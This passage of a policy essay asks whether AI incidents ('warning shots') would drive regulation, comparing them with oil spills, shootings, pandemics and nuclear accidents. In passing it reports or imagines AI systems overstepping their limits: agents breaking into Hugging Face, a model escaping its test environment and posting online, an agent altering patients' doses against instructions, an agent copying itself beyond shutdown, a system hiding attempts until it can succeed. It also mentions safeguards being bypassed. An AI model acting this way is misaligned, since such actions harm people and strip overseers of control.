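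Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children all scored well too. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and those about existential risk had the lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

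The ranking is good evidence that existential risk is a poor choice for most audiences if a campaign can use only one of these themes, but it is much weaker evidence about mobilization. The method compares messages only with each other, so it does not show how many people any of them would persuade. Nobody in the survey had to sign or attend anything. The researchers also work for organizations that run or advise campaigns and favor this kind of message, and three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction.

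The study's six themes did not include data centers and electricity bills, the complaint that people organized around most visibly in the following year. Jobs, the highest-scoring theme, produced much less organized action.

The researchers' focus groups suggest why. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as a way to protect them. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. In June 2025, 57% of people surveyed across five countries, about 2,000 in each, worried about what AI would do to employment. But people usually lose jobs a few at a time and in different places, and an employer can give several reasons for a layoff. No council holds a hearing where workers can object beforehand, and most office workers, unlike the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023, have no union.

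Harm to children is easier to attribute. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit, and rose only in August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI. His case gave people an identifiable victim and a company to hold responsible, though the researchers acknowledge that searches can be a passing reaction to the news.

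### Whether everyday harms lead to action on catastrophic ones

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday harms can also reduce catastrophic risk. If enough people are angry about how chatbots affect children, legislators may require companies to test models before release, hire independent auditors, accept liability for damage and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this to environmental policy, which combined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy into one lasting agenda. They say the comparison is not a prediction and that legislators might stop at symbolic measures such as age limits for chatbots.

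The opposite worry is that legislators will neglect catastrophic harms in favor of everyday ones, because they can attend to only a few issues and will prefer those their voters mention. Suppose a governor makes technology companies pay for their own power plants. Residents' bills stop rising, the governor can claim to have stood up to the AI industry, and the companies can train the same models as before. Similarly, legislators who funded cameras and counselors after school shootings could say they had responded, even if they left gun laws unchanged.

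Unlike most everyday complaints, opposition to data centers could directly slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers, and the Washington Examiner describes its purpose as ensuring "the safety of humanity". A national moratorium would probably make it harder for companies to train larger models. But when one county refuses a data center, the developer usually looks for another site, and the refusal does nothing to make the models there safer.

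There is little direct evidence on whether attention to AI's immediate harms displaces attention to existential risk. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less worried about its immediate harms. This suggests that people can worry about both, but the experiments tested the reverse effect and measured concern rather than how legislators spend their time.

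The elections give some support to the more optimistic view. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, both won House seats with help from Public First. Colorado's original law mainly concerned discrimination by software in decisions such as hiring, while Wiener's law concerns catastrophic harm. Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign and won a competitive seat in a year when most voters were thinking about prices.

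## Which AI events would resemble the cases that succeeded

Opponents of data centers won binding decisions without any disaster. The AI agent break-ins came much closer to being a focusing event, but they had led to no binding law by early December 2026. The older cases had equally mixed results. The table compares them.

| Case | Focusing event? | Concern beforehand | Proposal ready | Main resistance | Mobilization | Binding result |
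|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Yes | Wide but vague | Yes, since 1975 | Industry; House against Senate | Mostly existing groups | Federal law after 17 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Already polarized | Regulator had the powers | Nuclear industry | Large | Stricter regulation |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | No | Great fear, rarely mentioned | Yes | The president | Very large | None on the freeze; later limits on missiles and testing |
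| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Mostly | About 90% for background checks | Yes, but a poor match | Organized gun owners | On both sides | State laws only |
| Parkland, 2018 | Mostly | Wide | Yes, from other states | Gun-rights groups | Very large | Florida law after 23 days |
| Uvalde, 2022 | Mostly | Wide | Yes, from the states | Weakened gun-rights groups | Strong existing groups | Modest federal law after a month |
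| Bird flu, 2005–06 | No, too gradual | Mainly specialists | Yes | Almost none | None | Two laws; funding soon fell |
| COVID-19, 2020–22 | Only partly | Mainly specialists | Only from 2021 | Weak on preparedness, strong on restrictions | Mainly against restrictions | Huge relief spending, modest reform |
| ChatGPT, 2022–24 | Partly | 37% mainly concerned | In the EU, not in Congress | Some companies and governments | Little | EU rules; a US order, since revoked |
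| AI agent break-ins, 2026 | Nearly | About 60% feared losing control | Several drafts | The president, some companies | Little | None so far |
| Data centers, 2025–26 | No | Growing | Refuse the permit | Developers | More than 140 local groups by 2025 | Local refusals, a state moratorium |

### What separated lasting change from brief attention

Prior concern explains little. It was wide in most of these cases, including several where nothing binding followed.

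A prepared proposal comes closest to being necessary. In nearly every case that led to a binding rule, somebody had drafted the rule before the event, or a regulator or council already had the power to act. But a proposal is not enough. The president rejected the freeze campaign's proposal, Manchin and Toomey's would not have stopped the Sandy Hook gunman, and the benefits of the Biden administration's pandemic proposal were so widely spread that no group of voters would have missed it.

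Visible harm puts an issue on the agenda quickly. But the freeze campaign and the opponents of data centers both mobilized without a disaster to point to, and after Sandy Hook visible harm was not enough to produce a federal law. Its main effect seems to have been to make it politically harder to block an existing bill, as happened after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

Agreement about who was to blame probably mattered as much. Everybody knew whose tanker had run aground, and the obvious remedy was to make such companies pay. After COVID-19, people blamed half a dozen culprits, most of whom had defenders.

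Organized supporters matter most after news coverage fades. Earthquake engineers returned to Congress with a plan after each earthquake, and campaigners won cuts to the MX program after the big marches had ended. Pandemic preparedness had almost no opponents, so Congress passed laws easily. But it also had no organized supporters with votes to offer, and Congress let the money run out.

Repetition helped when a new event came before people had forgotten the last one, and especially when it affected different people. The three oil spills of June 1989 met both conditions, and the Uvalde shooting came soon after the one in Buffalo. Similar events spread over years can become routine instead.

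How long a result lasted also depended on its legal form. The oil spill law and the agency that Congress created during the bird flu scare both survived. One-time grants ran out, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

Eleven cases cannot show how much each feature contributed, because the features tend to occur together. A group with many members usually also has a draft bill, and both make its opponents look weaker.

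### Quiet failures

Most of these cases are famous, which is a reason to distrust any pattern in them. Suppose each of 100 accidents has a 5% chance of leading to a law. About five will, and historians can find visible harm, a culprit and a draft bill behind each of those laws. To learn whether these features make a law more likely, they would also have to check how many of the other 95 accidents had all three.

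*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study tested whether scores rose more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries where floods, storms and other natural hazards in the earlier period had been worse than the country's long-term average. About three-quarters of the countries improved and a fifth got worse, but those that had suffered more disasters than usual, or deadlier or costlier ones, did not improve more than the others. The relationship between disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative.

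Chile and Japan had similarly severe disasters by this measure. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, one of the largest increases anywhere, but Japan's hardly moved. The disasters alone therefore cannot explain Chile's increase.

The study has limits. Governments may rate themselves too generously, and because the study averages 22 measures, a major new law that raised one of them by two points would raise the average by only about 0.1. The study also covers natural hazards, which lack a company to blame. Still, it is good evidence against expecting a disaster to produce better policy by default.

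Research on protest movements has the same problem. *To Act or Not to Act* examined 20 communities that faced controversial proposals for large energy projects, and found movements in only ten. *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, a book-length comparison of such communities, concluded that there was very little opposition overall and that studying only successful struggles makes movements seem more common than they are. Opposition to data centers may also seem more common than it is, because nobody seems to have counted the towns where a developer applied for a permit and no opposition group formed.

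In technology policy, the size of the harm is also a poor guide to the public or political response. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve events, or kinds of event, that activists used to argue for policies, and rates the harm and relevance of each. The cloning of Dolly the sheep in Scotland harmed nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet opposition to those crops rose sharply across Europe in the following years. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, but AI Impacts found no significant policy changes on risky virus research. The list was partly a quick compilation, and it has the same bias toward events that people remember.

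AI has had quiet failures of its own. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published in August 2026, describes several that preceded the Hugging Face attack:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude model to do 80% to 90% of the work in several operations. The report made front pages, and interest had faded within a month.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims.
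- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public websites without instructions. The disclosure was in a 244-page document.

The essay suggests that the Hugging Face attack got more attention partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance. On August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. But Anthropic also publicized the Chinese operation, which did not stay in the news. The July attack may instead have gotten more attention because the AI developer was itself responsible, which gave officials an American company to question. The Mexican case had millions of victims, but they were in another country and the attacker was unknown.

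### Candidate AI events

The table below applies the comparison to eight kinds of AI event. Its entries are inferences from a small number of cases and do not estimate how likely each event is. Any of these events could have a stronger effect if it happened repeatedly.

| Event | Visible harm | Whom people would blame | Proposal ready | Organized group | Opponents of regulating AI | Policy it would probably favor |
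|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty misuse | Yes | The attacker, later the developer | Partly | Not at first | Weak at first | Limits on access to models; biosecurity |
| Long outage of an essential service | Yes | The attacker and the utility | Yes, for utilities | No | Strong | Security rules for utilities |
| Sudden layoffs at named firms | Yes | The employer | Partly | Unions, in some industries | Strong | Notice, severance, retraining |
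| Injury to identifiable people by an agent | Yes | The developer or operator | Yes | Victims' families | On the defensive | Liability; testing before release |
| Developer's admission of lost control | No | The developer | Yes | Small groups | Divided | Incident reporting; outside audits |
| Striking demonstration | No | Nobody | Partly | No | Strong | Research money; export controls; government testing |
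| Provocative government policy | Perhaps not yet | The government | Yes, repeal | Parties and advocacy groups | The government | A ban on that policy |
| Film | Only in fiction | Nobody | No | Existing groups | Prepared | None by itself |

**Mass-casualty misuse** would dominate politics at once, but attention might not turn to AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that favors an immediate halt to developing more advanced general AI, lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot and tests several possible disasters against seven of them. The event must be likely, early enough to matter, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must also attribute it to AI and turn against AI development as a result. The eighth condition is that a suitable policy is available, which the post doesn't test because it depends little on the kind of event.

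An AI-assisted pandemic would be hard to attribute to AI and unlikely to turn people against it. Investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus may carry no sign that someone used a chatbot to design it. The chatbot developer's records might show this, but an attacker could divide the work among several accounts and models. Scientists would also be using AI to find treatments, so the pandemic could become an argument for developing AI faster.

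A chemical attack on a train station would probably have clearer political effects than a pandemic, even if it killed far fewer people, because police often find an attacker's phone or computer within days, along with any chatbot conversations. Legislators would then turn to security measures already drafted, as they did with the Patriot Act. These would probably restrict who may use capable models, and perhaps who may publish them, rather than how companies train them.

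**A long outage** affects many people directly. In 2021, after criminals held Colonial Pipeline's billing systems to ransom, the company shut down a pipeline that supplied fuel to the southeastern United States. People queued for gasoline and bought more than they needed. A 2015 hack in Ukraine was technically more impressive, but it cut off power to about 230,000 people for only a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that disruption to daily life matters more than technical sophistication.

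Within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the federal agency responsible for pipeline security used its existing powers to order operators to report attacks and review their defenses. If hackers used AI to cause a power outage, officials would probably respond similarly, because they could regulate power companies immediately, while establishing AI's role might take months. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay on the politics of AI, Leicht expects this mistake and advises policy organizations to invest in identifying AI's part in a disaster while people are still paying attention.

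**Layoffs** could produce a large movement if they were sudden and concentrated. Suppose AI eliminates 20,000 office jobs. If one bank dismisses all the workers on the same day and tells investors that software will replace them, they share an employer and a grievance, and they have somewhere to protest. If 400 firms each leave 50 posts unfilled over two years, nobody can identify the victims. Leicht thinks gradual losses are more likely, and he expects politicians to consult unions and employers rather than people who work on AI safety. The resulting laws would deal with notice periods, severance and retraining. They could slow AI adoption in some industries without making the most advanced models safer.

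**Injury to identifiable people by an agent** resembles the successful cases most closely. For example, an agent managing a hospital's medicine orders might change several patients' doses against its instructions, and two patients might die. The case would involve families, a hospital, a developer and a log of what the agent did. Hawley's demand that companies pay for the damage they cause and Ohm's proposal for strict liability would both fit such a case. The main weakness is that the developer could call the failure a defect in one product and fix it, much as the nuclear industry responded to Three Mile Island with better gauges and training.

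Even this event could go unrecognized if it happened in many places at once. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that causes several thousand deaths in intensive care units. The first hospitals blame a power failure or faulty software. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has stopped following the story, and the country is arguing about end-of-life care instead.

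**A developer's admission that it lost control** has already happened, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Such an admission settles who is to blame and is hard to dismiss as scaremongering by activists. *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, conceded that "AI doomers" calling for more oversight had a point. The natural remedy is to make companies report such incidents. LawAI supports this, arguing that companies know far more about these risks than the government does.

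But an admission also advertises the product. An article in Lawfare uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims, so that warnings about AI also market its power. Companies can also respond to each other's admissions with promises, as Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of others did after the attack when they announced a voluntary safety alliance. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* dismissed the alliance as no substitute for government action. An admission would have more effect if the danger continued, for example if a developer could not shut down an agent that had copied itself elsewhere. The story would then last for weeks, and the companies could not present it as a test that went wrong and was over.

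**Striking demonstrations** impress officials more than ordinary voters. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) traces a shift in the Trump administration's approach to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos. The model's ability to find weaknesses in software alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June Trump ordered the voluntary testing system. Later that week the government imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government lifted the controls two weeks later.

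This was a fast response to a capability that had done little visible harm. But officials can respond to a demonstration by speeding up development as easily as by slowing it down. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, Congress passed a large education law within a year, and the United States entered the space race. If the next striking AI model is Chinese, Congress would probably respond more as it did to Sputnik.

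**A provocative government policy** could do for AI what Reagan's talk of surviving a nuclear war did for the freeze campaign. It gives people a culprit and a simple demand, that the government stop. One example is deploying armed police robots. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that pictures of machines suppressing a crowd would be visceral, but that people would probably blame the police and the manufacturer rather than the companies developing advanced AI. Another example is a new attempt to cancel state AI laws. The Senate rejected the last attempt almost unanimously, so governors and legislators of both parties might resist again. A movement of this kind can grow very large, but it has to defeat or outlast the government.

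**A film** seems the least likely event to change policy directly, judging by *The Day After*. It could still matter if another event followed. When the accident at Three Mile Island began, people who had just seen *The China Syndrome* already had an idea of how a reactor could fail and a company could lie about it.

### When shocks led to international agreements

National laws may not be enough for AI, because companies in several countries are developing it. An international agreement requires more than a domestic law does, and few disasters have quickly led to such an agreement.

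The best example is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident, which made the need for an agreement on early notice easy to explain. Within five months, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. Three Mile Island had led to no treaty, because its harm stayed inside the United States and American regulators could fix most of the problems it revealed.

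Governments could also negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employed both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The Soviet Union was already a member. Creating such a body during the Cold War would probably have taken years. But a severe accident and an existing institution are not enough to produce a binding agreement. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

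The agreement to protect the ozone layer took longer to prepare. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs in 1987. The United Nations had organized negotiations before the hole was reported, and governments had already adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, although AI Impacts lists the convention as a result of the discovery. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs and the main opponent of regulation, came to support it because the company had begun to see a market for substitutes.

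These cases suggest that an agreement is most likely when the harm crosses borders, everybody agrees on its cause, a trusted institution exists, and the most powerful governments and companies can accept an available remedy. COVID-19 spread worldwide, but governments argued about its origin and are still negotiating part of the pandemic agreement.

AI has no institution comparable to the atomic agency, and governments see one another as rivals. An outage in several countries traced to a single AI system would probably be the best opportunity for a treaty. Even then, a treaty requiring governments to warn each other seems much more likely than one limiting how companies train AI, which would require the leading countries to give up far more.

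Smaller steps can help later, though. American utilities founded a body after Three Mile Island that led to no treaty, but after Chernobyl, nuclear operators worldwide used it as the model for an international association.

### The dispute over warning shots

Some AI safety researchers have long expected an incident to create the political will to regulate. Kahn and Forlini report that several spoke of needing a "Three Mile Island for AI". A more cautious view is that incidents have a cumulative effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not prompt regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed officials. The history of oil spills and shootings gives some support to the idea of a cumulative effect.

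Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When a chatbot threatens a user, one person concludes that AI is dangerous, while another sees a funny bug that the company will fix. A warning shot by definition does no terrible harm, so people can always take the outcome as reassurance. Birkland avoided a similar circularity by speaking of "potential" focusing events. The best answer to the objection is that people's conclusions are not arbitrary. If an AI attacks a real company and the AI's developer admits it, there is less room for disagreement than there is over an odd conversation.

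The term "risk awareness moment" is meant to avoid the problem by describing the audience instead of the event. It means a point after which the people who matter for a decision are so worried about extreme AI risks that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. These are measures that had seemed politically unthinkable or that impose a heavy burden, such as close monitoring of what companies do with their largest computer clusters. The cause could be an accident, a book, a series of small incidents or a gradual change of mind. The audience depends on the decision, since voluntary company rules may only require worried executives, while a national law may require worried legislators and voters.

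This distinction is useful because the break-ins of 2026 seem to have affected some senators much more than the public. But nobody can observe the threshold directly, so it is hard to tell whether such a moment has occurred until somebody adopts a drastic measure. The moment may come too late for officials to design anything, or people may understand the danger and decide that the benefits of AI are worth it. Governments may also want an agreement but not trust each other to keep it.

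Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and calls it a fantasy that a disaster will bring easy support. She thinks an incident persuades only people who already know enough to see what it means. In her own case, she knew that many linguists thought a computer would need some built-in grammar to use language as people do. When ChatGPT managed without it, she concluded at once that AI would surpass human abilities in her lifetime, and within months she had changed careers. She argues that activists should spend their time persuading people now, and that hoping for deaths is wrong in any case.

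The cases support Elmore's insistence on groundwork, though not all of them support the kind she recommends. Few Americans in 1989 understood the dispute over state liability laws that had blocked the oil spill bill, and Congress passed it anyway. The groundwork that mattered there was drafts, committees and lobbyists. Around Three Mile Island, some people with no previous interest in nuclear power became activists within weeks. Public understanding seems to matter more for building a mass movement than for passing a law. Someone who expects public attention to come in short bursts might therefore spend less time on petitions and more on drafting bills. Elmore, however, thinks the same work is right whether or not a disaster comes.

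Leicht accepts that shocks change politics but doubts that the change would be helpful. He compares a badly chosen response to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against the kind of attack it had faced in the First World War. For example, a fake video that causes a stock market panic could become the first big AI scandal, and legislators would then pass a law on fake videos. He thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians take positions in response to it that they later defend. Current AI policy advisers could also lose influence to whoever speaks for the victims.

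After the Hugging Face attack, experts disagreed about open models, which anyone can download and run. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that the United States should support them, because Hugging Face had needed a Chinese one to defend itself. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict them, and thought that governments would then have to help defend the organizations that could no longer use them.

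Congress rejected background checks after Sandy Hook but passed a gun law after Uvalde, which is evidence against Leicht's claim that there is only one shot. The first response to a disaster often leaves behind organizations that do better next time. If Leicht were right, the opportunity might already have passed in 2023, when ChatGPT forced most politicians to decide what they thought about AI, but several of them have since changed their positions. His advice to form alliances with unions and other groups before a crisis makes sense whether or not there is only one shot.

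Other writers doubt that a clear and survivable warning will come at all. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive would come from a much weaker system. Companies could then argue that the solution is a smarter one. Leicht adds that safeguards may stop amateurs from misusing AI while a well-funded group finds a way around them, so the first serious attack could also be enormous.

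The best reply is that companies build many flawed systems before a very capable one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did something alarming while people could still stop them. If each of ten successive systems had a 20% chance of a visible failed attempt, the chance of at least one would be 89%. But this assumes the ten chances are independent. Developers might train visible attempts out of all the systems in the same way, or a system might wait until it expected to succeed. Even if an attempt were visible, people might not be persuaded by it.

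*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) argued that governments had responded so poorly to COVID-19 that nobody should expect them to handle AI well after a similar warning. *If Anyone Builds It*, which Soares later co-wrote, points out that scientists in most of the world were still free to make viruses more dangerous to study them, although even a small chance that such research had caused the pandemic seemed reason enough to ban it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody has proved where the virus came from. A confirmed laboratory accident would be a fairer test of how governments respond to a warning about a technology.

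Others think no disaster is necessary, because leaders will act once they understand they are in danger themselves. A senator can vote against a gun law at little personal risk, but an AI system that killed everyone would kill senators too. People who hold this view compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognized before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union declared that they wanted nuclear disarmament.

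The nuclear comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. The governments that first understood what nuclear weapons could do raced to build them, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on terms for disarmament. For decades their leaders knew that a war would probably kill them and their families, but they were more afraid of falling behind. Senators in both parties made the same argument about falling behind China after the Hugging Face attack.
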